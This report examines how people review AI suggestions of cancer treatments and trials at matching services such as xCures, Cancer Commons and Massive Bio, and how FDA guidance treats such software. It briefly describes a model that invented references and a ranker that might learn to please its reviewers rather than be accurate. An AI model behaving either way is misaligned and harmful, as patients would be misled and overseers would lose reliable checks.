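# Human review of AI treatment and trial suggestions in remote cancer matching services

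## How remote cancer matching services work and what a reviewer does

Remote cancer matching services are companies or charities that use a patient's medical records to suggest cancer treatments or clinical trials from a distance. The service receives the records electronically, and its software picks out the relevant facts and compares them with databases of drugs and trials. The service then sends a report to the patient, the patient's oncologist or both. Because the software makes mistakes, services use human review, in which a person can change, remove or approve an AI suggestion before it reaches the patient.

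Remote cancer matching services exist because there are many options and finding them by hand is slow. *AI-Augmented Clinical Decision Support in a Patient-Centric Precision Oncology Registry* (Shapiro, Stuhlmiller and colleagues, 2022), a preprint from the matching company xCures, reports more than 5,000 cancer trials recruiting in the United States and estimates that a general oncologist faces about 3,000 pages of new guideline text a year. Every trial has eligibility criteria, the requirements and exclusions that determine who can join. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) reports 60 or more criteria for a typical phase I cancer trial, which tests a drug in people for the first time, mainly for safety and dose.

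Most cancer patients get their care in community clinics, where molecular expertise is scarce, according to Pishvaian, Blais and colleagues in *A virtual molecular tumor board to improve efficiency and scalability* (2019). Finding suitable trials is laborious even for specialists. Pishvaian and colleagues asked five gastrointestinal oncologists to list the three best trials for each of three invented pancreatic cancer cases. Each case took 20 minutes on average, and their lists differed. A full manual check of one patient's chart against trial criteria takes about 120 minutes, according to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026).

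Fewer than 10% of adults with cancer join a treatment trial, according to *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*. Refusal doesn't seem to be the main reason, since Kern cites studies in which 55% to 80% of eligible patients who were invited accepted.

### One patient's path through a service

Ruth, an invented patient, is 64 and lives three hours from the nearest large cancer center. She has pancreatic cancer that has spread to her liver. Her first treatment was FOLFIRINOX, a combination of four chemotherapy drugs, but her latest scan shows that the tumors have grown. Her oncologist, who treats many kinds of cancer, proposes a second chemotherapy. Ruth wants to know what other options she has.

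Most patients need trial information when one treatment has failed and another has to start soon. Kern cites evidence that when this information was delayed by 48 hours after a scan showed progression, 20% of patients started another treatment before they heard about a trial.

Ruth signs up online and consents to the collection of her records. She may not need a referral; Cancer Commons, a donation-funded American service, does not ask for one. There can be thousands of records to collect. *Proton pump inhibitors are detrimental to overall survival of patients with glioblastoma* reports a median of 2,404 clinical records per patient, from a median of 46 places of care, among glioblastoma (brain cancer) patients in xCures's registry. Some of the records will be scanned pages and faxes.

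Software then has to reduce the documents to a short set of facts. Newer systems do this with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce human-like language. These models summarise messy documents well, but they can also state falsehoods fluently. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Berman (2025) asked an older, small model for treatment suggestions with references, and 17% of the references did not exist.

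*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Kentucky prototype that extracts 14 categories of facts needed for matching, including the diagnosis, earlier treatments, laboratory values and other illnesses. The prototype has so far been tested only on synthetic records.

A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumor, such as a mutation, that guides the choice of treatment or trial. Ruth's tumor has a mutation in ATM, a gene involved in DNA repair, so trials of PARP inhibitors (drugs that block another repair mechanism) are worth considering. ECOG performance status rates how well a patient functions in daily life on a scale of 0 to 5, where 0 is fully active and 4 is completely disabled. Most cancer trials set a limit on it. Because 5 means death, many papers, including Kern's, give the scale as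 0 to 4.

Matching, the next step, can start from one trial and search for patients, or start from one patient and search for trials, as *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* explains. A service working for Ruth searches for trials. The Kentucky prototype searches the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov several times, first with the precise diagnosis and then with broader synonyms, because the registry may list the same disease under another name. Adding the synonyms increased the number of candidate trials tenfold, to an average of 950 per patient. The software compares each candidate with the patient's facts and gives it one of four labels: eligible now, possibly eligible in future, not eligible, or more information needed.

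No reviewer will read all 950 assessments. Leach and colleagues intend the reviewer to concentrate on confident matches and ambiguous cases, which is sensible, but it means the reviewer will probably never see a trial that the software wrongly labels "not eligible".

One nurse or scientist may then review the shortened, ranked list, or the service may convene a virtual tumor board. A tumor board is a panel of cancer specialists who discuss a case and agree on options, and a virtual one does this by video or written messages. Ruth's reviewers might strike out a trial with no site she can reach, move another up the list and ask for a newer blood test. The service then sends the report.

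### "Eligible" is not "recommended"

That report may contain a list of trials, a ranked list of treatment options, or both. Treatment options can include trials, standard drugs, off-label drugs (approved for a different use) and expanded access, which means getting an unapproved drug outside a trial.

A reviewer can check a list of trials largely against written rules. For example, the protocol Kern invented to test his software admitted pancreatic cancer patients aged 18 to 80 with an ECOG status of 0 or 1, bilirubin of at most 1.2 mg/dL and creatinine of at most 1.5 mg/dL (blood measures of liver and kidney function). To check the bilirubin rule, a reviewer would compare Ruth's latest result with the limit.

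Ranking treatments takes more judgment. In the scheme of Pishvaian and colleagues, each option gets a total score from 0 to 9, the sum of three subscores for how well the tumor's biomarkers support it, the evidence in that type of cancer and the patient's treatment history. As a made-up example, suppose that a second chemotherapy gets 0, 3 and 3 for Ruth, a total of 6. A PARP inhibitor might get 2 for evidence from other cancers and 3 because she has never taken such a drug. The two options tie if the reviewers consider the ATM evidence weak (1 point), but the PARP inhibitor comes first if they consider it moderate (2 points). One defensible judgment can therefore change the ranking, and there is no answer key for checking which ranking is right.

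When a matching service calls Ruth eligible, it can mean at most that her documents meet the criteria it was able to check. The service's work resembles prescreening, which means checking records against eligibility criteria before the trial site formally screens the patient. Formal screening takes place after the patient has signed a consent form and involves a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. Kern reports that roughly a quarter of the patients who reach formal screening turn out not to qualify. In earlier studies that he cites, prescreening could not give a definite answer for 20% to 25% of patients because data were missing or ambiguous.

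Even if Ruth qualifies for a trial, a good clinician might advise against it. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction central to TrialGPT 2.0, a system from the US National Institutes of Health built for clinicians and trial specialists. The paper labels a trial "eligible but not recommended" when the patient could join it but a clinician would not advise pursuing it now. It gives three possible reasons: the trial is purely diagnostic, offers little expected benefit over standard care, or conflicts with the patient's overall treatment plan. For example, a study that only tests a new kind of scan might accept Ruth but do nothing for her cancer. A reviewer who only checks the eligibility criteria will approve that study because Ruth meets them, even though it would not help her.

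### Four questions to ask of any review

"Reviewed by experts" can describe very different arrangements. Four questions help to tell them apart.

The choice of reviewer depends on the task. A trained nurse or research coordinator can compare a blood value with a threshold. Deciding whether Ruth should try a phase I trial before a second chemotherapy requires someone who treats pancreatic cancer, and weighing the ATM mutation may require a molecular scientist.

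At a minimum, the reviewer sees a list of trials with a score beside each. TrialGPT 2.0 provides more, with a rationale and separate entries for supporting evidence, possible incompatibilities and missing information. Leach and colleagues argue that this sort of written reasoning lets a clinician trace where the model went wrong. It does so for errors in the reasoning, but much less well for errors in the facts the model relies on. If the software never extracted Ruth's ATM mutation, the explanation will be coherent but will not mention it. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to open the original laboratory report, which is far easier when each extracted fact links to its place in the source document, as Shapiro and colleagues describe.

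Some reviewers might only be able to approve or reject suggestions, while others can add options, reorder them, or correct a fact and run the matching again. The ability to add options matters most, because rejecting bad suggestions doesn't supply any good ones that are missing.

If the service's report goes only to an oncologist, another professional reads it before the patient acts on it. If it goes to the patient, either alone or at the same time as the oncologist, the service's own reviewer is the last person who can stop an error before the patient sees it.

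### Automation bias

A review can look strong on all four counts and still fail, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which both kinds occurred.

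An error of commission could occur with a trial that excludes anyone who has already had platinum chemotherapy. Ruth has had FOLFIRINOX, which contains the platinum drug oxaliplatin, but her notes never use the word "platinum", so the software marks the criterion as satisfied. The reviewer knows what FOLFIRINOX contains, but she sees the tick and approves the trial.

An error of omission could occur if the ATM result were in a faxed report that the software could not read. The list would then include no PARP inhibitor trials. The reviewer might check every listed trial, find them all reasonable, and never ask why a patient with a tumor test on file has no trials matched to a mutation.

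High workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. The nearest equivalent in matching is probably the label "not eligible", which likewise implies that the reviewer has nothing to look into. People are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable, according to the same paper, so reviewers may check better software less carefully.

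A reviewer can also miss an error for reasons other than automation bias. The reviewer may lack the knowledge to spot it, or the records may not contain the fact that would reveal it. Demonstrating automation bias requires showing that the reviewer would have done better without the machine's suggestion, or with a correct one.

The confirmation rate, which is the share of AI suggestions that reviewers approve, is easy to confuse with the detection rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that they catch. Suppose that software makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers approve 95. The confirmation rate is 95%, but the detection rate could range from zero, if all five rejected suggestions were good, to 50%, if all five were wrong. The confirmation rate alone therefore doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors, and neither rate accounts for trials that the software never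 suggested.

### Reviewing a patient one has never met

A hospital doctor who doubts a chart entry can usually go and see the patient, but the service's reviewer usually has only the documents. This is a problem for ECOG status, which, as Kern notes, relies heavily on clinical judgment. Five weeks ago, Ruth's oncologist watched her walk into the room and recorded a 1. She now spends most of the day in bed, which would make her a 3. The trial accepts only patients with a 0 or 1, so the software reports a match based on the old score. However carefully the reviewer reads the documents, they will see nothing wrong. A phone call to Ruth would reveal the change, if the service makes such calls.

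The reviewer may also never find out what happened to the patient. Shapiro and colleagues describe patients' outcomes as among the most important signals for improving their system, and as the most delayed. Pishvaian and colleagues collected outcomes for at least six months after each report, so an organisation can learn something from them. But the outcomes may not reach the reviewer who approved the suggestion, and without them she has little chance of discovering that she has been approving too much.

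The treating oncologist provides a separate, later check. Pishvaian and colleagues note that their reviewers were not responsible for treating the patient, and Cancer Commons strongly encourages patients to show its recommendations to their oncologist, whom it calls the "primary treatment provider". Ruth's oncologist will see at once that her performance status is no longer 1. He is less likely to notice that a PARP inhibitor trial is missing, since limited local molecular expertise was part of the reason for using the service. He can also check the report only if it reaches him, which may be after Ruth has set her hopes on the first trial in it.

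If Ruth applies, the trial site will examine her, repeat the blood tests and review her past treatments, and the trial's investigator will make the final decision on eligibility. The site should find the platinum drug in that review, though screening takes time she may not have. But the site screens her only for its own trial, so its staff have no reason to look for the trial missing from her list.

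## What the services' own documents say about their review

Matching services publish little about how their reviewers work. The most detailed account covers xCures, which runs the registry behind the glioblastoma figures above, and Cancer Commons, the charity that accepts patients without a referral. For other services, the evidence is mostly press releases, registry entries and websites, nearly all written by the services' own staff. Such documents are good evidence of who was supposed to do what, but much weaker evidence of what happened in practice. They also go out of date quickly. xCures staff described their review in detail in 2022, but by 2026 the company had a different main business.

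### xCures and Cancer Commons in 2022

Cancer Commons and xCures worked closely together in 2022. Patrick van der Valk, who headed marketing for both, called xCures "a technology platform for Cancer Commons" in *Cancer Commons and xCures Hope to Use Real-World Data to Improve Care* (2022), a Let's Win article for people with pancreatic cancer. Patients joined XCELSIOR, a registry that collects records and tracks outcomes but doesn't assign treatments. The registry's protocol (xCures, 2021) names xCures as the funder and Cancer Commons as a partner.

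xCures gave the name xDECIDE to the process that turned a patient's records into a report. Shapiro and colleagues, who describe it step by step, are insiders: they include the chief executive of xCures and the founder of Cancer Commons.

People checked the facts of each case before anyone looked at treatments. Software picked out cancer terms from the documents, and trained data abstractors oversaw their transfer to a structured form with fields for the diagnosis, stage, treatment dates and biomarkers. Staff then compared the entries with the source documents. The last step was a medical review for missing facts and for important features of the case that the form had not captured.

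These checks catch different errors. If the software had copied Ruth's bilirubin wrongly, comparing the entry with the source would expose the mistake. The comparison would not reveal an ATM result in an unreadable fax, because if nobody had extracted the result, there would be no entry to compare. Only the medical reviewer could catch that omission, by asking why a patient with a tumor test on file had no test result on her form. There was a lot of material to review, since the registry held more than 750,000 pages for just over 2,000 patients, or roughly 375 pages each.

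The facts then went to xCORE, a group of models that ranked treatments from a library of about 12,000 options. The library came from clinical trials, published case reports, treatments that registry patients had received, and combinations that tumor boards had proposed. Separate models scored the options on different kinds of evidence: the text of trial listings, databases that link biomarkers to drugs, earlier tumor board rankings, rules taken from experts' arguments, and patients' outcomes. Another component weighted the scores and combined them into one ranking. Nobody can read 12,000 options for each patient, so one that xCORE ranked low would probably reach the report only if a reviewer thought of it independently.

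xCures employed PhD scientists with expertise in molecular pharmacology and cancer biology to review the ranking. Their dashboard let them correct the patient's facts, generate a preliminary ranking, add, remove or reorder options, write reasons and release the approved report. These are wide powers. A scientist who knew that FOLFIRINOX contains platinum could correct Ruth's treatment history, and one who found the ATM result could add a PARP inhibitor. But whether a woman weakened by four chemotherapy drugs could tolerate another combination is a question for clinicians who treat such patients.

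The virtual tumor board had three to five of those clinicians and two or three of the company's scientists. The clinicians were generally division leaders at academic centers or members of national guideline committees. They met by video or exchanged written messages. They worked from xCORE's options and a case summary that covered the patient's cancer history, biomarkers, other illnesses, current drugs and family history, and summarized the latest imaging report. Adding specialists to a board does little to correct an error in that summary, because they all rely on it and would all miss the ATM mutation, for example, if it were left out.

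The board also saw xCORE's ranking while forming its own view, which can lead to automation bias. Each clinician could have listed options before seeing xCORE's, but Shapiro and colleagues describe no such step.

After the discussion, the scientists assembled a report with reasons and citations. The patient and the oncologist received it at the same time, so the oncologist couldn't stop an error before the patient saw it. In the press release that launched xDECIDE, xCures (2021) said simultaneous access would let the two go through the options together, which is an advantage. xCures also told oncologists in the release that "all possible options have been evaluated". No service can promise that, and the promise could do harm by giving Ruth's oncologist a reason not to consider a PARP inhibitor when he otherwise might have.

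After the first report, xCures periodically requested new records. If the new facts changed xCORE's output, the patient and the oncologist received a new set of options. Shapiro and colleagues do not say whether a scientist had to approve the updated list. This gap is important because a change in a patient's facts usually means the disease has just progressed.

### How many patients had a tumor board

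It is unclear how often clinicians took part. Shapiro and colleagues write in their overview that the scientists' review led to a tumor board "if necessary". Elsewhere they describe the board as the normal next step. In another passage, they write that the reviewers may be "one expert or a panel".

By early 2022, more than 2,000 patients had enrolled, and xCures had held over 150 boards for cancers of the brain and central nervous system and about 100 for pancreatic cancer. That is roughly one board for every eight enrolled patients, but these figures aren't enough to work out how many patients received AI suggestions that no doctor had seen. Some patients may have enrolled without ever receiving a report, for example because their records were incomplete. A single outside expert, rather than a board, may have reviewed other cases. The 2,000 also include people with breast, ovarian, colorectal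 and other cancers, for which the preprint gives no board counts.

It is fairer to compare patients with the same type of cancer. If each board discussed a different patient, there were enough boards to cover about 23% of the registry's 650-plus patients with central nervous system cancers and about 33% of its 300-plus patients with pancreatic cancer. That assumption looks about right for pancreatic cancer, because Let's Win reports that the board reviewed 103 unique pancreatic cases between September 2020 and December 2021, or six to seven a month.

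Most enrolled patients with these cancers had therefore probably not had a tumor board review by the time of the count. If a patient received a report without review by a tumor board or an outside expert, the company's scientists were the last people to check it. This fits the 2021 press release, in which xCures described PhD scientists as overseeing each report and mentioned tumor boards only as one source of the insights behind it. The preprint doesn't give the number of reports sent, so readers can't calculate what share a clinician had reviewed.

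Clinical judgment mattered for much of what the boards discussed. Only 38% of the options they presented were clinical trials, and 29% were off-label drugs, which have no eligibility criteria to check.

### How reviewers' decisions train the ranker

xCORE learned from the people who reviewed it. When a board agreed on a ranking, xCures used that ranking as training data, and it gave more weight to cases that outside oncologists had reviewed than to cases that only its own scientists had reviewed. The experts' arguments went in too. If a clinician opposed a drug because of something in the patient's history, staff recorded the argument as a rule linking that feature to that drug for that condition. They had recorded more than 500 rules by 2022.

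With this design, a correction made for one patient can improve the suggestions for the next. But the training depends on the quality of the review. Suppose xCORE wrongly ranks a second chemotherapy above a PARP inhibitor for 20 patients like Ruth. Careful reviewers would reverse the order every time, giving the model 20 corrections to learn from. If the reviewers trusted the ranking and reversed it only five times, the training data would contain 15 cases in which experts appear to have endorsed the error, and training would do little to correct the model.

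The company would have trouble noticing if the model were learning to produce what its reviewers approve, because the confirmation rate would rise and the software would seem to be improving.

Giving outside oncologists more weight helps if they form their own views. If they also defer to the ranking, their approvals do more damage than the scientists' because they count for more. xCures also learned from the treatments that patients and oncologists chose, but people mostly choose from the options they are shown. Outcomes are a better corrective because a tumor grows or shrinks regardless of what the reviewers thought. But outcomes arrive late and exist only for treatments that patients received, so if xCORE never suggests a drug, there may be no outcomes to show that leaving it out was a mistake.

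Shapiro and colleagues report no evidence that this happened at xCures. They had only recently deployed xCORE when they wrote, so most of the first 250 boards probably ranked options without seeing its output. The risk would grow as rankings from later boards replaced these in the training data. xCures could have measured the influence of xCORE's list by having some boards rank the options before seeing it, then comparing their rankings with those of boards that saw it from the start.

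### What the two organisations do in 2026

xCures now mainly collects and organises medical records. When it announced a $46 million funding round in June, xCures (2026) called itself a "healthcare data company", and according to *xCures unveils expanded AI health data platform supporting all therapeutic areas*, its platform now covers patients with any condition. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes software that xCures supplies for other organisations to offer under their own names. A person verifies their identity and authorises the retrieval of their records, and the software turns them into structured data with links to the sources, which the person can share with a doctor.

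One partner is the Colorectal Cancer Alliance, a patient organisation. In February, xCures (2026) announced that it would support BlueHQ, the Alliance's personalised support hub. This division of work affects review because whoever advises the patient relies on facts that a different company extracted, and needs a way to check them against the original documents. The source links make that check possible, but someone still has to open them.

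It is unclear whether xCures still convenes tumor boards. FindATrial's *A platform for personalized cancer treatment options*, last reviewed in May 2026, describes XCELSIOR as operating through a virtual tumor board, with patients enrolling via Cancer Commons. MTEC, a medical technology consortium, lists an xCures portal that offers AI-assisted treatment reports. But directory entries often go unchanged for years, and the *xCures Observational Study* page from Emory University's Morningside Center marks a joint project as on hold. It is safest not to assume that a patient who signs up today will get the 2022 process.

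Cancer Commons still advises patients directly. According to its web page *Expert Guidance for Advanced Cancer*, oncology nurses and clinical scientists study the patient's tumor tests and treatment history and recommend a plan. Most patients receive their report within 7 to 10 business days after the charity gets their complete records, and patients with urgent cases can often get initial guidance within 48 to 72 hours. More than 30 physicians advise the charity, but it doesn't explain how often they look at individual cases.

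The report goes to the patient, so the charity's own experts are the last to check it beforehand. Unlike a reviewer who works only from documents, they sometimes phone the patient. One patient with glioblastoma recalls in a testimonial that the team called to learn more about his diagnosis before studying his case. A call like that could catch an outdated ECOG status.

Cancer Commons does not describe any software that ranks treatments in this service. If the nurses and scientists find the options themselves, they have no AI suggestion to defer to, and the service doesn't involve human review of AI in the sense used here. That may change, because Cancer Commons says on a page about its history and leadership that it is building technology to reach the 600,000 Americans diagnosed with advanced cancer each year. The same page says it has helped over 13,000 patients since 2011, which averages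 to fewer than 1,000 a year. To reach 600,000 a year without hiring vastly more experts, it will have to reduce the time they spend on each patient and leave much more of the work to software.

Cancer Commons also runs an observational study in which laboratory tests help to select approved drugs outside the usual guidelines. According to its guide to the study, a patient whose oncologist is unable or unwilling to prescribe such a drug can ask the study coordinator for help in finding another oncologist. This helps patients whose doctors are too cautious, but a patient may still get the drug after an oncologist has refused it for a good reason. The treating doctor is therefore a less dependable check than the usual advice to "show it to your oncologist" implies.

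### Massive Bio's nurses, oncologists and assistants

Massive Bio, an American company founded in 2015, matches cancer patients to clinical trials. Its clearest statement about review came in November 2022, when chief executive Selin Kurnaz said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Data is the key* that a certified oncology nurse reviews and audits every matching report before the patient and the clinician receive it. That arrangement is better suited to checking written criteria than to choosing between a trial and chemotherapy. Kurnaz did not say whether the nurse sees the original records or can add a trial that the software missed.

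Her statement would be true whether the nurse spent 40 minutes with the records or 40 seconds with a summary. Even an honest description of a workflow can't show which is closer, because that depends on what reviewers do when they are tired, behind schedule and used to the software being right. To find out, we would need to know how long they spend on each report, how often they open a source document, what they change and, above all, how often they catch known errors. The same applies to the source checks at xCures and the experts at Cancer Commons.

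Later descriptions mention other reviewers. In an April announcement about a study of patients it had matched in 2024, Massive Bio (2026) described oncologists confirming the matches. They confirmed about three-quarters of the candidates, according to figures in the review article *Agentic systems in computational pathology*. UCSF's listing for the company's patient registry, *SYNERGY-AI*, states that patients' own doctors make all treatment decisions, with an AI matching report and support from a virtual tumor board. Nurses, oncologists and tumor boards may all be involved at different stages, but a patient who reads that "experts" checked her report can't tell which of them did.

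In November 2025, Massive Bio (2025) also announced Dr. Arturo AI, a set of AI agents that converse with patients and clinicians and carry out tasks, "always with human oversight". The announcement did not explain what the oversight consists of. Part of the supervision was automated. A software layer called Radiant Core monitored the accuracy of data and supervised the other agents, and people could intervene.

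By May 2026, the company was describing DrArturo AI as an assistant for clinicians and the new Phoebe AI as a navigator for patients (Massive Bio, 2026). Phoebe's tasks include education, "trial awareness", record reminders, referral coordination and explanations of next steps. The announcement doesn't mention anyone checking Phoebe's messages before patients read them. Checking messages during a live conversation would be impractical, so at least some of them probably reach patients unreviewed.

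How much this matters depends on what Phoebe tells patients. A reminder to upload a scan is harmless. If Ruth asks whether a trial would suit her and Phoebe replies that it looks promising, Ruth has received an AI suggestion that the nurse did not review. The company would need a firm rule to separate trial awareness from suggestions, and it has not described one. Patients can also download matching reports through the company's Patient Connect service. The 2026 announcement mentions human navigation for that service but doesn't repeat the 2022 statement that a nurse audits every report. This does not prove that Massive Bio has dropped the audit, but a patient would be right to ask whether it continues.

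For clinicians, DrArturo AI refers a case to a person "when uncertainty is high". This is a much narrower check than reviewing every case. It catches errors that come with a high uncertainty rating, such as a misreading of a blurred laboratory result. It misses the error about Ruth's platinum drug, because the software wrongly marked that criterion as satisfied and nothing triggered a referral. A service that relies on such referrals therefore needs evidence that its software tends to report high uncertainty when it is wrong.

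### Services that report to clinicians

Other services put a second professional between their reviewers and the patient. Tempus, an American company that sells tumor sequencing, uses nurses to review possible matches in its TIME trial program, which works with oncology practices. The practice can then consider what it knows about the patient before discussing a trial with her.

Perthera, the company behind the virtual molecular tumor board that Pishvaian and colleagues described in 2019, had its experts discuss cases in an online chat room at times that suited them. This makes it much easier for busy specialists to contribute. It also lets each expert read the earlier comments before writing their own, so five experts who agree may not all have reached their views independently. The written discussions at xCures would have had the same weakness.

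### Who pays for the service

Patients paid no money for xCures reports, but *xCures Inc*, a listing for research customers, said "Cancer patients pay with their data." Researchers used that data to study how treatments perform in ordinary care. According to the Fibrolamellar Cancer Foundation, a charity for a rare liver cancer, xCures also managed clinical trials and expanded access programs and planned to work with drug and diagnostics companies.

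Massive Bio sells patient recruitment, prescreening and other services to organisations that need trial participants. Its undated company description, *Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma*, says it serves close to two dozen drug companies, contract research organisations (firms that run trials for drug companies) and healthcare providers. Cancer Commons relies on philanthropy and partnerships. It lists the chief executive of xCures among its advisers, and one of its directors also sits on the xCures board.

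A service that earns money from data benefits from signing Ruth up whatever treatment she chooses, unless it also manages one of the trials on her list. A service that recruits for drug companies has a reason to prefer its clients' trials. Being paid for each patient who enrolls gives it much more motive to approve a doubtful match than being paid a fixed fee for software.

Sponsor payments probably wouldn't lead a reviewer to approve a trial that plainly excludes the patient, because the trial site would reject her and the service would look careless. The danger is greater when she is eligible for a trial but it isn't recommended for her. Approving it breaks no written rule and may please a client. Automation bias adds to this commercial incentive, since approving the software's suggestion is also the easy choice. Omissions are even harder to notice. If the best trial for Ruth belongs to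 a company that isn't a client and the software doesn't list it, the reviewer has no prompt to look for it and the service earns nothing from finding it.

Expert reviewers can have interests of their own. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the clinicians on xCures's boards also served as investigators on many trials. That experience helped make them good reviewers, but it also meant a board might discuss a trial one of its members was running. Scientific authors can have similar ties. Subha Madhavan, a coauthor of the 2019 Perthera paper, reports a leadership role and an ownership interest in the company in disclosures published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO).

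None of this shows that payment has changed a reviewer's decision at any of these services, and a company's own publications are unlikely to reveal it if it has. A service could test for this by publishing how often its reviewers remove clients' trials and how often they remove other sponsors' trials. If they removed 5% of clients' trials and 20% of the others, payment might be the reason, or the clients' trials might suit the patients better. An outside oncologist could check whether they did by judging a sample of both without knowing which sponsors were paying.

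## What law and official guidance expect of the review

Lawmakers wrote the main rules on human review for medical software and AI in general, not for cancer matching services. In the United States, the right kind of review can help keep a service's software outside medical device regulation. In California, it can also remove the duty to tell patients that AI wrote a message. The European Union instead requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. None of these rules sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch.

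### When software escapes American device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the exclusion applies only if the software meets all four of these conditions:

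1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as facts about a patient or published studies.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
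4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

The FDA judges a product's purpose from its labels, its advertising, its maker's statements and the circumstances in which it is distributed. A small-print disclaimer might therefore have little effect if a service promised on its homepage that AI would find each patient's best treatment.

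FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. FDA issued this guidance on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. The guidance is not binding, and companies can meet the conditions in other ways. FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but it keeps many of the agency's earlier policies, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

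The format of Ruth's tumor test result could determine whether the software is a device. FDA treats a single test result in a medical record as medical information, but it treats genetic sequences, including variant files from a sequencing machine, as patterns. In one FDA example, a clinician enters a lung cancer patient's result from an FDA-authorized mutation test, and the software lists approved drugs for that result. This software is not a device if it also allows independent review. In another example, the software analyzes the variant file itself and recommends approved treatments, and FDA considers it a device. Software that used the ATM mutation from Ruth's written laboratory report would therefore be less likely to be a device than software that analyzed her variant file, even if both gave her the same advice.

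The FDA also expects software to use patient information whose relevance is supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The tumor board rankings that helped train xCures's models might not qualify as such sources. The FDA's examples of cancer treatment lists involve approved drugs for the patient's type of cancer, whereas xCures's boards mostly presented trials and off-label drugs.

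The software may give the professional a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific treatment directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, points out that the agency has not said such software meets the condition against specific directives, and that it could change its mind about enforcement.

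The choice of reviewer also has legal consequences. FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Registered nurses, pharmacists and physicians all qualify, even a nurse who knows little about ATM mutations. A PhD in molecular pharmacology is not enough, so the scientists who reviewed xCures's rankings would have met the definition only if they also held a clinical license.

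### What FDA means by independent review

The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient, point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data, and put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader.

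Two of FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. In the first, which FDA doesn't consider a device, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies. The clinician can open the full study reports and see how strong each study is, which studies best match the patient and what warnings apply to each drug. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in a similar way. Its users have enough time and training, and they know which facts about the patient the software considered. But FDA considers this software a device because users can't open the full studies and the software doesn't identify the closest matches or show the drugs' warnings.

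A service that gave its nurse only a list of options with a score beside each would probably fail this standard. A warning about missing data could also help with errors of omission. If the software couldn't read the fax containing Ruth's ATM result, a note that it had found no tumor test results might prompt the nurse to look for them. Such a warning would not help with the platinum error, because the software had Ruth's treatment history and misinterpreted it. To catch that error, the nurse would need to see that the software had ticked the platinum criterion based on a record of FOLFIRINOX.

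FDA is concerned about automation bias, particularly when people must act urgently, so it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to allow independent review. The 2022 guidance also counted urgency against software under the condition about recommendations to professionals. The agency now considers urgency only under the independent review condition, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

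FDA's examples of urgent software include alarms for stroke and sepsis and a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours. Ruth's choice is less urgent, and FDA assumes in its chemotherapy example that the decision is not time-critical. But even if the decision can wait a week, a nurse with 40 reports to approve by the end of the day may have only a few minutes for Ruth's. In its examples of software that passes, FDA assumes that the professional has enough time, but it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on caseload.

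FDA also asks for little evidence about the reviewers. Software makers should describe the studies that tested their algorithm, and some may need usability testing to see whether their design allows independent review. FDA does not tell them to measure how many wrong suggestions reviewers catch. The condition requires that reviewers have a real opportunity to check the software, but they can still miss errors when they do.

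### When the report goes straight to the patient

Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients rather than to health professionals is a device, but FDA will not necessarily regulate all of it. The agency's 2019 draft included a table stating that it would not enforce the device rules for some decision-support software aimed at patients. The law firm Cooley's article *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) explains that FDA left the table out of the 2022 final version and referred readers to its other policies on low-risk software. The 2026 guidance also omits the table and refers readers to those policies.

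The most relevant of these is FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019, reissued in 2022). It states that FDA intends to regulate software that gives patients treatment recommendations specific to them. But it also lists software that FDA does not consider a device, including software that helps match patients with "potentially appropriate clinical trials". FDA regards such matching as a form of patient education.

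A service that sends Ruth a list of trials she might qualify for therefore has a good argument that its software is not a device, even if nobody checks the list. If the service tells her to prefer a PARP inhibitor to a second chemotherapy, it is recommending a treatment. A report that ranks a trial above standard treatment is harder to classify, because it matches her with a trial but also helps her make a clinical decision. FDA says the educational software on FDA's list is not meant to help with clinical decisions.

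The hardest case is a service that uses software to rank treatments, has its own nurse approve the ranking, and sends the report only to the patient. None of the FDA's examples describes this arrangement.

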